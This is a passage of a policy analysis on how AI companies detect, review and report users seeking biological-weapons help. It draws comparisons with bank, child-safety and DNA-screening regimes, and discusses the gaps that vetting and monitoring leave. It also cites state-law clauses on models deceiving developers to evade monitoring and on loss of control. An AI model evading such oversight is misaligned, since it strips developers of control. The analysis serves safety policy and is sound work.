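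Much of the searching is hash-matching. Once a reviewer has confirmed that an image is illegal, its hash, a short code computed from the file, can go on a shared list. Every platform that uses the list can then check each new upload against it. Some types of hash still match after small changes to the image, such as resizing. A match is strong evidence because possessing the file is illegal, whatever the user's reasons for having it.

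Matching produced 12,614 of the 15,079 Anthropic reports mentioned earlier. A classifier that looks for new material produced another 2,018, and 193 concerned offences such as grooming and trafficking. Anthropic doesn't explain the remaining 254.

This method has no equivalent for new biological requests, because two people can ask for the same dangerous help in completely different words. A provider could keep fingerprints of documents from projects it had already banned, which might help it spot a returning user, but a new project would not match any of them.

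The classifier for new images is a closer comparison, since it also has to judge things nobody has seen before. But a reviewer can usually confirm its findings by looking at the image, and then add the file to the list. A reviewer often can't tell from reading a biology question what it is for.

### What the police do with the reports

Even reports about clearly illegal files can overwhelm the people who receive them. The CyberTipline received 36.2 million reports in 2023, nearly all from platforms (Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues, 2024, *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem*). Most went to other countries, but the 61 regional task forces that handle many of the American cases still received about 909,000, an average of roughly 15,000 each.

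The National Center considered only 49% of the 2022 reports actionable. The others lacked necessary information or concerned viral images that many people had already reported. An estimated 5% to 7.6% of reports to the task forces lead to an arrest. One officer estimated that 3.8% of the 2022 reports in his state had led to a child being rescued or offered support. Grossman and colleagues interviewed 66 people from platforms, the police, the National Center and elsewhere, and many of them called the system extremely valuable despite these rates.

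The main difficulty is choosing which reports to investigate. Two reports may look almost identical, each describing a person who uploaded one old image, when investigating only one of them would uncover a person who is abusing a child now. Platforms often leave out details that would help, such as the internet address used for the upload. Some forget to tick a box that marks an image as a meme, so officers spend time closing reports about people who shared it as a bad joke. In an illustrative case in *Challenges in the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (Grossman, Pfefferkorn and Shah, 2024), a detective studies a horrific video for half an hour before realising that she has already passed the suspect's case to a colleague.

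American law makes it hard to fix this by telling platforms what to send. Stanford Internet Observatory's *How to Fix the Online Child Exploitation Reporting System* describes two court rulings that cause problems. In 2016 a federal appeals court held that the National Center is a government entity or agent. If it told platforms what to look for, courts might treat the platforms' searches as warrantless government searches and throw out the evidence, so the National Center is reluctant even to publish best practices. In 2021 another appeals court ruled that police need a warrant to open a reported file unless someone at the platform has viewed it, which slows cases that rest on an automatic match.

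Both rulings could matter for AI companies. Stanford researchers quoted by Techdirt explain that the reporting law avoids requiring platforms to search because the searches are legal only if they are voluntary. If Congress ordered AI companies to search every conversation for weapons projects, defence lawyers would have a good argument for excluding the evidence. A duty to report what a company has already found for its own reasons would be easier to defend. It would also be legally safer for an employee to read each conversation before the company reports it, which is far easier for an AI company with a few hundred cases than for a social network with millions.

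### Screening DNA orders

Many laboratories order synthetic DNA online. Before shipping an order, the supplier can use software to compare it with a list of sequences of concern, which are stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. The supplier can also verify who the customer is and whether they have a legitimate use for the DNA. Checking the customer helps the supplier judge flagged orders, because a vaccine laboratory, for example, may have a good reason to order a sequence of concern. ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, guidance from the US health department, also recommends keeping records of such sales.

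A supplier knows more about an order than an AI company knows about a question. The order includes a precise sequence and a delivery address, and the supplier can hold the package for a week while it makes enquiries. An AI company usually has seconds to decide whether to answer, and it can't take the answer back.

DNA companies have few commercial reasons to screen orders. Several formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 to agree on voluntary safeguards, and its members now have most of the world's gene synthesis capacity. *Competitive Compliance* (Franz, Hovde and Weathers, 2026) points out that free software has made screening much cheaper, and cites a British analysis that found £3.50 in security benefits for every £1 spent. But most of those benefits go to the public rather than to the supplier that pays for the screening. A competitor that skips the checks saves the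 staff time needed to resolve flagged orders and can ship those orders sooner.

When screening is voluntary, an attacker could also look for a supplier that doesn't screen. *How to secure the DNA supply chain*, from the think tank Institute for Progress (IFP), sets a target of more than 80% of suppliers screening both orders and customers. Even if that target were met, up to a fifth of suppliers might not do both, so IFP also wants to make it hard for attackers to know which suppliers would let an order through.

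In their June 2026 letter, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft AI asked Congress to require sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA to conduct screening and keep records of their orders. Two DNA companies, Twist Bioscience and Ansa Biotechnologies, also signed the letter, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. The AI executives were asking for a legal duty on another industry, which is easier than asking for one on their own. The request is still sensible, because an attacker who needed synthetic DNA would have to get past the supplier whichever AI model they had used, including one that nobody monitors.

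In January, Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill to do this, the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*. It would have the Commerce Department write the rules, require audits, and impose civil penalties of up to $750,000 on companies, according to a summary by the bill tracker PolicyRisk. The House has a similar bill. Neither had passed by mid-November. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* urges Congress to combine them and pass the result early in its next term.

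A White House policy issued on 5 November will require anyone who receives federal money for life sciences to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers. These suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code), verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The government's National Institute of Standards and Technology will test the screening software and the suppliers by posing as an adversary. A laboratory that breaks the rules could lose federal funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

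The federal screening requirement for synthetic nucleic acids doesn't cover purchases by private companies, privately funded laboratories or individuals. A supplier with both federal and private customers may find it simplest to screen everyone, but one that sells only to private buyers doesn't have to change its practices. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that American rules could also spread screening abroad, because foreign suppliers will want to keep selling to the United States.

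### What carries over to AI companies

| | How certain is a flag? | US legal duty | Who receives reports | Feedback to the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money laundering | Usually uncertain | Monitor and report | FinCEN, then police | Very little |
| Child abuse material | Often nearly certain | Report what the platform knows of | National Center, then police | Limited, partly by law |
| DNA orders | Sequence clear, purpose less so | Only for federally funded purchases, fully from October 2027 | FBI and other federal authorities | Customer's answers, and government tests once the policy is in force |
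| Biological requests to AI models | Often uncertain | None to report individual users | Whomever the company chooses | Almost none |

The biological cases look most like money laundering, because an ordinary customer and a criminal can do the same thing for different reasons. *Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) proposes that providers of biological design tools copy the checks banks run on customers and share lists of users who have lost access.

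Takáts's result depends on short reports that don't convey how suspicious the bank is. AI companies have a large advantage here because they can send the conversation, explain what worried their reviewers and say how confident those reviewers are. This detail would be useless if the police got millions of reports, but in the earlier example only about 218 accounts remained after a second model's check, few enough for specialists to read closely.

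The DNA industry has the best answer to the lack of feedback. Government testers will send suppliers orders that their screening should flag, so a supplier can learn that its screening is weak without waiting for an attack. Testers could do the same to an AI company's reviewers, though the limits on planted cases described earlier would apply. A common standard would also help strict companies lose fewer customers to lax competitors, a problem that is at least as bad for AI because users can switch models in a minute.

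Other features won't carry over to AI. It has no list of forbidden questions comparable to a list of known images or DNA sequences, and no equivalent of a $5,000 minimum. All three industries also have a company in the middle of the transaction. The White House policy extends supervision even to machines that print DNA inside a laboratory, which will have to run only jobs that approved software has authorised. An open-weight model running on somebody's own computer has no such supervision, and its developer can't add it after releasing the model.

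Fines would need careful design because they could lead a provider to refer every flagged user to the police. Suppose the provider in the earlier example can refer a user for $100, and investigators would trace one in ten unreported attempts. Nine of its 10,009 flagged accounts belong to real attackers. If the only penalty were a fine for each traced attempt it had not reported, any fine above about $1.1 million would make referring all 10,009 cheaper than referring none. TD Bank paid far more than that. If the provider referred everyone, the police would receive about 1,100 referrals of innocent people for every attacker.

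## Changes to detection and access

A provider can fix some of these weaknesses without waiting for a law, starting with the order in which its reviewers read flags.

### A separate track for severe harm

If the same reviewers handle spam and weapons, a flag for a possible weapons project can wait behind thousands of trivial ones. If 20,000 flags are waiting and reviewers clear 2,000 a day in the order they arrived, a new flag waits ten days. By comparison, the customer who had Opus 5 draft an orthopoxvirus grant application finished in about an hour.

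A provider could send possible weapons work to a separate team with biology training, its own budget and a much lower threshold for reviewing an account. One alarming request would be enough for someone to look at the account, whereas OpenAI usually waits for repeated flags before it cuts off a developer. OpenAI and Anthropic may already do roughly this, but their headline figures don't show how long a biology flag waits for review.

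Two automated screens can keep the queue short. Suppose the provider with 10 million accounts handles one conversation per account per day. A probe that costs a hundredth of a cent per conversation checks them all for $1,000 a day and flags 1%, or 100,000, for a strong language model to read. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists one such model at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. At those prices, reading a 5,000-token conversation and writing a 250-token verdict would cost 5 cents, or $5,000 a day for all 100,000. If the model flags one conversation in 500, the reviewers get 200 cases a day, which take 50 hours at 15 minutes each.

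The first screen makes it unnecessary to run the strong model on everything, which would cost $500,000 a day. Reviewers would have 25,000 hours of work a day without the second screen.

With reviewers at $100 an hour, the whole track costs about $4 million a year. At the earlier figure of $1 million in harm to society per missed attempt, the benefit exceeds the cost if the track stops more than four attempts a year. The company loses only $10,000 per missed attempt, so the track would need to stop about 400 a year to save the company as much as it costs. A manager who had to justify the team by the money it saved would probably never get it approved, so the budget also needs to be separate.

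Classifiers that block answers in real time are a larger expense. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, puts their cost at "close to 5% of total inference costs" for some models. A company that spent $1 billion on inference, the computing work of answering users, would spend up to about $50 million on the classifiers. Amodei wrote this before Anthropic released the Fable and Mythos models, and newer systems that rely on probes may cost less.

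The weak point of a separate track is the sorting. In the orthopoxvirus case, the better clues were commercial. A provider that sent such clues only to its fraud team could ban the account for resale without ever reading the application. Running the second screen on accounts the fraud team is about to close would help. At 5 cents each, checking one conversation from each of the 11.4 million accounts Anthropic banned in early 2026 would have cost about $570,000.

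The specialists would also spend most days reading harmless virology, which can make them less alert, so they would need planted test cases more than the fraud team does.

### Broad blocking and trusted access

Even a specialist often can't tell a vaccine project from a weapons project by reading the conversation. A provider can avoid that judgement by blocking all dual-use biology on its strongest model, then lifting the block for scientists it has verified. The classifier then only has to recognise a topic, which is easier than recognising a purpose. The topic classifier had the higher recall of OpenAI's two monitoring stages in 2025, though its test was also easier.

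Anthropic's Fable 5 works this way, with the weaker Opus 5 answering the blocked questions. Anthropic says waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed Fable 5's release by weeks or months.

A false alarm does most users little harm under this arrangement. Suppose a weaker answer causes a student inconvenience worth 10 cents, and helping an attacker would cost society $1 million on average. By the earlier rule, blocking a request is worthwhile if the chance that it comes from an attacker is at least one in 10 million. If the block costs a drug company $1,000 in lost work, the threshold rises to 0.1%. Professional researchers therefore have the best claim to an exemption, although their questions also look the most dangerous.

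Anthropic announced in August that it had enrolled the first participants in an access programme set up with the US government. In September it was offering Mythos 5.1 only to a set of American organisations, but by November life scientists could apply for Mythos 5.2.

OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* covers its main models, and its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* describes a less restricted service for selected institutions. GPT-Rosalind is a separate series of models for life science research. OpenAI launched it in April for selected business customers (Axios, *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research*, 2026) and opened it to eligible organisations worldwide in June (Tarre, *OpenAI updates GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, 2026).

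| Programme | Who qualifies | What they get |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Life Sciences Verification Program | Life science professionals who pass vetting | Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with looser biology safeguards |
| OpenAI, Trusted Access for Biology Research | Organisations with a verifiable identity and a research purpose that fits their mission | Main models for approved biology work |
| OpenAI, Special Access Program | Select institutions with a service agreement | More detailed dual-use answers, but no help with weapons |
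| OpenAI, GPT-Rosalind | Organisations doing legitimate research to improve health, with strong security | OpenAI's most capable biology models |

Customers do much of the monitoring for misuse. OpenAI asks applicants to its biology programme to confirm that they have channels for reporting misconduct, controls against rogue employees, and a named person who oversees access. They must tell OpenAI within 24 hours if they suspect misuse, and cover its costs if someone sues over use that broke the terms. A four-person laboratory probably lacks the lawyers and compliance staff that a large drug company has for this work.

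AI researchers reacted angrily when Anthropic launched Fable 5 and people learned that it rerouted questions on biology and chemistry, according to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*. OpenAI admits that its standard safeguards cause "high friction for some researchers". Anthropic offers 10,000 scientists free or cheap subscriptions once the head of their laboratory has proved their position, but this verification doesn't allow biologists and chemists on the plan to use Fable for professional research.

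These complaints have some merit, because research on some of the blocked subjects can lead to medicines. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed from toxic components of snake venom. The researcher whose venom atlas was among the five Claude cases also cited medical aims.

Broad blocking is also limited by how much dangerous help the model that takes over will provide. Opus 5, which takes over from Fable 5 and 5.1, drafted the whole orthopoxvirus application. As the weaker models improve, Anthropic will have to keep deciding which are still weak enough to leave open. Anyone who passes the vetting can get more dangerous help than the public can, so safety depends heavily on the vetting.

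### Know-your-customer checks

Trusted access assumes that people who can pass the checks rarely want to kill strangers. Amodei thinks this is usually true, because anyone able to release a plague today probably has a doctorate, a promising career and a lot to lose. A strong model could give the same ability to an angry person with none of those things, and identity checks are a way to tell that person from the expert.

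In *Know Your Scientist*, Feldman and colleagues propose three tiers of checks for biological design tools, such as models that design proteins:

- **Tier I, vouching.** A researcher applies through a university, company or hospital, which confirms who they are and what they plan to do. The provider decides which institutions to trust, with stricter conditions for riskier tools, and refuses anyone on government lists of sanctioned people, terrorist groups and restricted companies. Independent scientists can look for an institution to sponsor them.
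- **Tier II, screening of outputs.** Software compares each design with known pathogens and can hold a suspicious one until a person has checked it against the declared project. A flu vaccine developer who generates something like a flu protein may carry on. Someone who claimed to be studying mitochondrial genomes would have to explain it.
- **Tier III, monitoring of behaviour.** The provider adds up small signs over time that the work doesn't match its stated purpose. A person, rather than the software, decides whether to suspend access.

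An institution that keeps vouching for troublesome users can lose access for all its staff, which gives it a reason to vet them properly. Feldman and colleagues think providers could start immediately, without a new law.

The proposal fits protein design tools better than chatbots, as its authors recognise, because the public has little need to design proteins but many good reasons to use a chatbot. A chatbot provider can't get university references for 10 million customers.

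*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) describes a scheme that suits chatbots better. Experts would sort biology into categories by risk, and the provider would attach a check to each. In the paper's example, basic knowledge is open to everyone, protocols for the gene-editing method CRISPR require an identity check, and questions about viral surface proteins require a biosafety certificate. Customers would have to pass a check only when an answer fell into a restricted category. If the classifier was unsure, the provider could answer but keep a more detailed record.

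This would be fairly cheap. Wybitul estimates that a one-time identity check costs less than $2 per user. If 5% of the 10 million customers eventually needed one, the total would be less than $1 million. Even a crude system that required verification for every question about pathogens would affect only about 0.85% of queries, according to an estimate from Anthropic's usage data. These figures are projections, and Wybitul acknowledges that nobody has validated a classifier for such categories.

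The loss of privacy is harder to quantify. A provider would hold a file of real names linked to sensitive questions, which hackers and governments would want. Wybitul suggests privacy-preserving logs and manual approval for scientists in countries that don't issue the required certificates.

Suppose the applicant is a government vaccine institute that also does secret weapons research. It vouches for its own scientists, and it is on no sanctions list. If the software flags a viral protein, vaccine development is a plausible explanation. The scientists work steadily on the project they declared, so their behaviour raises no alarm. Under Wybitul's scheme, they can present genuine passports and biosafety certificates. OpenAI's terms require misuse to be reported within 24 hours, but the person responsible for reporting it works for the institute.

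The applicant passes every check, because each one relies on documents or explanations that the institute can supply. Feldman and colleagues concede that a state could set up a front institution, and that careful misuse by a real employee is hard to detect. Such an employee need not be working for a government. Amodei mentions Bruce Ivins, a US biodefence researcher who "seems to have orchestrated" the anthrax attacks of 2001. Ivins would have been given access on the strength of a reference from his employer.

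To catch such cases, a provider needs information that the institute doesn't control, such as intelligence about a country's weapons programmes. American laboratories that hold the most dangerous pathogens already appoint their own responsible officials and decide who gets in, but the Justice Department assesses the individuals first. Feldman and colleagues suggest that a federal agency could vet users of the riskiest models in a similar way. That could help against a foreign front institution, but not if the government doing the vetting also runs the weapons programme.

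The checks are much more useful against loners, who would have to find a sponsor or steal an identity. The checks also leave a name on file, which might deter some people and would help investigators after an attack. The five Claude cases, however, involved scientists with apparent links to institutions, so vouching alone would have been a poor safeguard.

### Retention and resellers

A provider cannot monitor activity over weeks if it deletes each conversation as soon as it ends. Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has required 30 days of storage for its Mythos-class models, which include Fable, even for customers with zero data retention contracts. The original rule also covered customers who use the models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft.

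Under Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, no employee can read stored conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open one if, for example, an automated system has flagged it, and a log they can't alter records each access. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it.

Many business customers refused the data retention requirement. Banks, healthcare providers and law firms couldn't adopt the models because storing proprietary data would break privacy rules, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. Some of their material is legally privileged or commercially secret, so an outside reviewer may not be allowed to see it. Adding another company that holds data also means notifying customers and rewriting contracts, according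 to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*.

In September, Anthropic began letting eligible customers use Fable 5 and 5.1 with zero data retention until it finishes a replacement called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. It still stores Mythos 5.2 data for 30 days by default, but eligible cybersecurity customers who already have zero retention can keep it for now.

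Under the new system, conversations can stay in the customer's own cloud storage, encrypted with the customer's keys. Anthropic's software checks a rolling window of traffic for patterns such as attempts to develop biological weapons, and sends any flags to the customer's staff. Anthropic's staff don't have to read anything. The service is free, but customers pay their cloud provider for storage. Anthropic planned a broad release for the autumn, but its November terms for Mythos 5.2 still treated the system as unfinished.

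OpenAI is testing a different arrangement, called Private Safety Processing, with early customers. It looks for misuse across related interactions and sends OpenAI a narrowly defined safety signal while preserving zero data retention, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). The difference matters for severe misuse because OpenAI learns that something is wrong.

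Anthropic's design should work well for a bank whose employee's password has been stolen, since the bank wants to know. It would work badly for the vaccine institute with a secret weapons programme, because it would privately warn the institute that its work had attracted attention. The chikungunya platform reached Claude through partners with zero data retention. If those partners had used the new system, they would have received the flags, and Anthropic would have depended on them to pass the warning on.

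A narrower rule could send severe biology flags to both the customer and the provider, and let the provider keep the flagged conversation for perhaps 90 days. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the provider would store about one in 1,000 harmless conversations. Anthropic's zero retention agreements already allow some retention, since the company keeps the results of its safety classifiers and may store prompts and answers where it needs to combat misuse. Customers would have more reason to accept the exception if the provider published what triggers it, who reads the material and when it is deleted.

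Even 30 days of full storage is short for biology, because someone who spends four months planning never has more than about a quarter of the work in storage at once. Keeping the classifier's scores for a year would let an investigator see that an account had raised biology flags every week since spring, without storing what the customer wrote. The scores could still reveal sensitive information, such as a drug company's new interest in toxins, and they would not help with an account that never scored highly.

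Resellers also limit what a provider can detect, because the provider sees the reseller's account but not the people using it. A contract could require resellers to verify their customers, cut someone off when the provider finds severe misuse, and attach a fixed code to each person's requests, which OpenAI already recommends to developers. A reseller may fear that the provider will use this information to take its customers, which is reasonable when both sell to the same businesses. If the codes were random, the reseller could keep customers' names to itself unless a case became serious.

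Cloud partners also need clear duties. Under Anthropic's 30-day rule, conversations through Amazon Bedrock or Google's platform stay in Amazon's or Google's systems, so the companies have to agree on who reads a flagged conversation and who closes the account. These agreements would not bind the unauthorised resellers in the Claude cases, who used fake accounts and had no reason to honour a contract, so the provider still has to find such resellers itself.

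### Better measures of success

A new wave of card thieves could double Anthropic's total of 11.4 million bans next year, and the increase would look like progress even if the company had become no better at finding weapons projects. A team that looks for those projects needs a measure that gets worse when the team misses one.

Estimated recall is the most useful figure, and the provider can measure it with planted test cases. The provider should publish the number of cases along with the percentage. If reviewers catch seven out of ten, their true recall on such cases could plausibly be from 40% to 89%. If they catch 700 out of 1,000, the range narrows to 67% to 73%.

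Review time matters because a customer may keep getting help while a flag awaits review. Suppose reviewers close 95 of 100 severe flags in four hours and the other five in three weeks. The median is four hours and the average is 29 hours, and neither figure shows the three-week delays. The provider should therefore report the slowest cases as well as the typical one.

Returns after a ban are harder to count, as OpenAI's failure to connect Van Rootselaar's two accounts showed. Few known returns could mean that bans work or that the provider is bad at recognising banned users who come back.

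A provider could estimate how many returning users it misses by comparing two ways of spotting them. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake similarly, by catching fish twice and counting how many turn up both times. Suppose shared devices and cards reveal 40 returning users, similar requests reveal 30, and 20 people appear on both lists. The second method has found half of the people on the first list. If it also finds half of all returning users, there are about 60 in total. The provider has found 50 of them, so it is missing about ten. The true number missed is probably higher, because someone who changes their device and card may also be careful about what they ask.

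These measures cost little compared with the classifiers, but they can distort how reviewers work. Reviewers under pressure to be fast may dismiss cases without reading them properly. To catch this, a second person could recheck one in 20 dismissed cases, which at about 200 cases a day means ten cases and two and a half hours of work. Reviewers may also learn to recognize the company's planted cases, so outside specialists should write some of them.

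Publishing too much detail would help attackers choose a method, so a provider could publish its overall recall and review times and show the results for each kind of test only to government testers such as the UK AI Security Institute. OpenAI could include the public figures in the safety reports it has promised to publish every six months from early 2027.

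## Changes to incentives and law

A company that could make all these changes may still decide not to, because a specialist team costing $4 million a year would protect the public far more than it protects the company. Laws, lawsuits and insurance can give the company more reason to act, but some could also give it a reason to search less thoroughly for misuse.

A rule that penalises companies only for what they knew favours those that never look for abuse. Suppose two companies each have a customer who is planning an attack. Reviewers at the first company flag the customer but wrongly decide that the case is harmless, while the second company has no reviewers. After the attack, the victims' lawyers will find proof that staff at the first company saw warning signs, but no such proof at the second. Testing how well each company searches for abuse would instead favour the company with reviewers,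 even if no attack ever happens.

### What companies must report

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI, meaning the most powerful general-purpose models. All three require developers to report a "critical safety incident" and define it in nearly identical words. The California text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists four kinds:

- Someone gains access to, changes or steals a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and this leads to death or injury.
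- A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Only the deception clause can apply before anyone is hurt, and it covers the model's behaviour rather than the user's. If a customer asks for help with a biological weapon and the model refuses, the developer has nothing to report. Even if the model answers, the developer has nothing to report until the answer contributes to harm.

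A catastrophic risk must also involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. For weapons, the model must have given "expert-level assistance". An attack like the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people, would probably fall outside the definition even if a model had helped with every step.

All three states require developers to tell a suitable authority within 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But this deadline applies only once there is a critical safety incident, so it doesn't cover a customer who is still planning.

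| | Who receives reports | Usual deadline | Does a user's blocked or attempted misuse count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 (since January 2026) | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | No |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | No |
| Illinois, SB 315 (from January 2027) | Emergency management agency and attorney general | 72 hours | No |
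| EU code of practice (voluntary) | EU AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | 2 to 15 days | Not by itself |

Earlier versions of the New York and California laws were broader. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* describes an earlier text that also covered events suggesting a model could cause critical harm. That text's examples mostly concerned the model or its weights, so a customer's blocked request might not have qualified. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 with amendments that brought it closer to California's law, according to *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act* (Gluck, 2026). The amended definition covers the same four kinds of incident as California's (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*).

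A California State Senate press release had listed "model-enabled CBRN threats" (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) among the incidents developers would have to report. Threats are a much broader category than harm that has occurred. Late amendments also made death or injury a condition in the clauses on stolen weights and loss of control, according to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*.

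The EU's code of practice comes closer to covering attempts. Developers can choose to follow it to comply with the EU's AI Act, which the European Commission was due to start enforcing against them in August 2026, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for serious harm to health. They must report even if they only think it reasonably likely that their model was involved.

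The code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but didn't. Signatories have to include data on near misses only if it seems connected to a serious incident that did happen, and they can leave it out of the initial report. A developer that stopped 50 attempts to build a weapon would have no incident to report if none of the attempts were linked to a later attack.

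However, the code does require signatories to search police reports, news stories and social media for serious incidents involving their models. This could help a company discover an attacker it had missed. Under the code, companies should also keep track of relevant information before any incident, because evidence "may be lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time they learn of one.

### Promises that the law can enforce

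The state laws' rules on safety frameworks could do more for detection than incident reports, which do little. Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must publish a safety framework and follow it. Suppose a company promises in its framework that specialists will review every severe biology flag within a day. If flags then wait for three weeks, California can fine the company even though nobody has been hurt. But each company writes its own framework, so the safest legal choice is to promise very little.

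California may also fail to notice when a developer breaks a promise. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, points out that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance and depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. This is a good point, because poor abuse monitoring produces few visible signs.

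The law protects whistleblowers who are responsible for assessing critical safety risks. They can go to the attorney general or a federal authority if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. That might protect a reviewer whose managers ignored a serious weapons project. It wouldn't apply in a case like Tumbler Ridge, where OpenAI staff feared a shooting, because the danger would be too small to meet the definition of catastrophic risk.

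The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* goes further by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor can see unredacted documents and must assess the developer's internal controls. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but payment can't depend on the findings, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. After each audit, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

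An auditor might discover before an attack that a company had left most of its traffic unmonitored, as TD Bank did. However, the audit tests compliance with the Act's rules on frameworks and transparency, so if a framework never promised to measure recall with planted cases, the auditor couldn't treat the lack of such tests as a violation.

The fines are also small. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, and New York's is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Suppose a company promises a specialist team, saves $4 million a year by not funding it, and has a 50% chance of getting caught each year. A $1 million fine would cost it an average of $500,000 a year, so it would save money by breaking the promise. A $10 million fine would cost it an average of $5 million a year, so funding the team would be cheaper. Bad publicity and multiple violations would raise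 the cost of breaking the promise, but a company with $50 billion in revenue could still treat these fines as a business expense.

### Federal proposals

No US federal law requires an AI company to report a user who seeks help with a biological weapon. Federal law also does not require developers to evaluate a model's risks before releasing it, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Threat Prevention Act*, a proposal published on 4 December 2026. The proposal would make independent safety testing compulsory.

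The main proposals in Congress concern models more than users. A House bill proposed in June would require developers to report dangerous capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). Collab365's *US lawmaker proposes mandatory reporting for serious AI safety failures* reports that the proposal, by Representative Nathaniel Moran, also covers security breaches and safety incidents. Developers would have seven days to tell the Commerce Department, which would alert Congress to the most serious cases within 48 hours. The proposal didn't yet include penalties.

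Anthropic has drafted its own bill, which would let the government block a model that posed an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026). Unlike the states' incident rules, the bill would apply before any harm occurred. But it would give a company little reason to look for dangerous customers once the government had allowed a model's release.

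A duty of care would probably improve detection more. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that in September senators were debating whether to let the commerce secretary ask developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. If "reasonable steps" included tests with planted cases, limits on review time and checks on dismissed flags, a company could satisfy the duty by improving its detection work, as Italian banks could satisfy their inspectors. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) notes that the draft would also override state AI laws. A weaker federal standard could therefore replace Illinois's audits.

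### Liability and insurance

Lawsuits can make a company pay for harm that would otherwise fall on strangers. In the earlier example, a miss cost society $1 million on average and the company only $10,000, so society's threshold was 0.01% and the company's was 1%. If investigators traced half of the harm to the company's model, and the company had to pay for that half, an average miss would cost it $500,000. Its threshold would fall to about 0.02%, close to society's.

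This works only if the company can afford to pay. Suppose the average harm of $1 million per missed attempt comes entirely from a one-in-10-million chance of causing an epidemic that costs $10 trillion. A company worth $1 trillion can pay at most a tenth of that. Investigators trace only half of such attacks, so the company's average liability is $50,000 per miss, and its threshold is about 0.2%. For a company worth $10 billion, the average liability is $500 per miss and the threshold is about 17%, the same as for the online shop.

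Raising damages from $10 trillion to $20 trillion would not give a company more reason to prevent an attack if the lower award would already bankrupt it. Liability therefore works best for attacks whose damages a company could pay without going bankrupt, and worst for small developers and the largest epidemics.

Some legal rules could discourage detection. In 1976 the California Supreme Court held that a therapist who has good reason to believe a patient seriously endangers an identifiable person must take reasonable steps to protect that person. The case began when a patient killed Tatiana Tarasoff, whom nobody had warned. Most US states now recognise some version of the rule, according to News Arena India, which discusses whether AI companies should have a similar duty.

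The comparison with therapists fits a threat against a named person much better than a biological attack, which may have no identifiable victim. A therapist also can't avoid hearing what a patient says, whereas an AI company can choose not to read its customers' conversations. If the duty began only when staff recognised a danger, the company could reduce its legal risk by employing fewer reviewers. A better rule would also hold the company responsible for failing to take reasonable care to look for dangers.

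A separate bill in the Illinois General Assembly would have the opposite effect by shielding developers from liability for critical harms unless they caused them intentionally or recklessly. To qualify, developers would have to publish safety protocols and meet the bill's other conditions. Recklessness could be hard to prove if a company had never noticed the customer misusing its model.

Insurance could reward a company for reducing risk before anything went wrong. Suppose a law required a developer to carry $10 billion of cover, and an insurer thought there was a 0.1% chance each year of having to pay all of it. The premium would be at least $10 million a year. If a specialist team halved the risk, the company would save $5 million a year, which is more than the team would cost.

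An insurer can't tell whether the team halves the risk, because it has no record of past AI-assisted epidemics and nobody knows how many real attempts the company misses. It could instead use audits and planted tests, and charge companies more if they did badly. But if every company paid the same premium, insurance would weaken the incentive to look for misuse, because the insurer would bear much of the loss. The cover would also pay for only a thousandth of an epidemic that cost $10 trillion, so the insurer's inspections would matter more than its payout.

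### Lawsuits and the FTC inquiry

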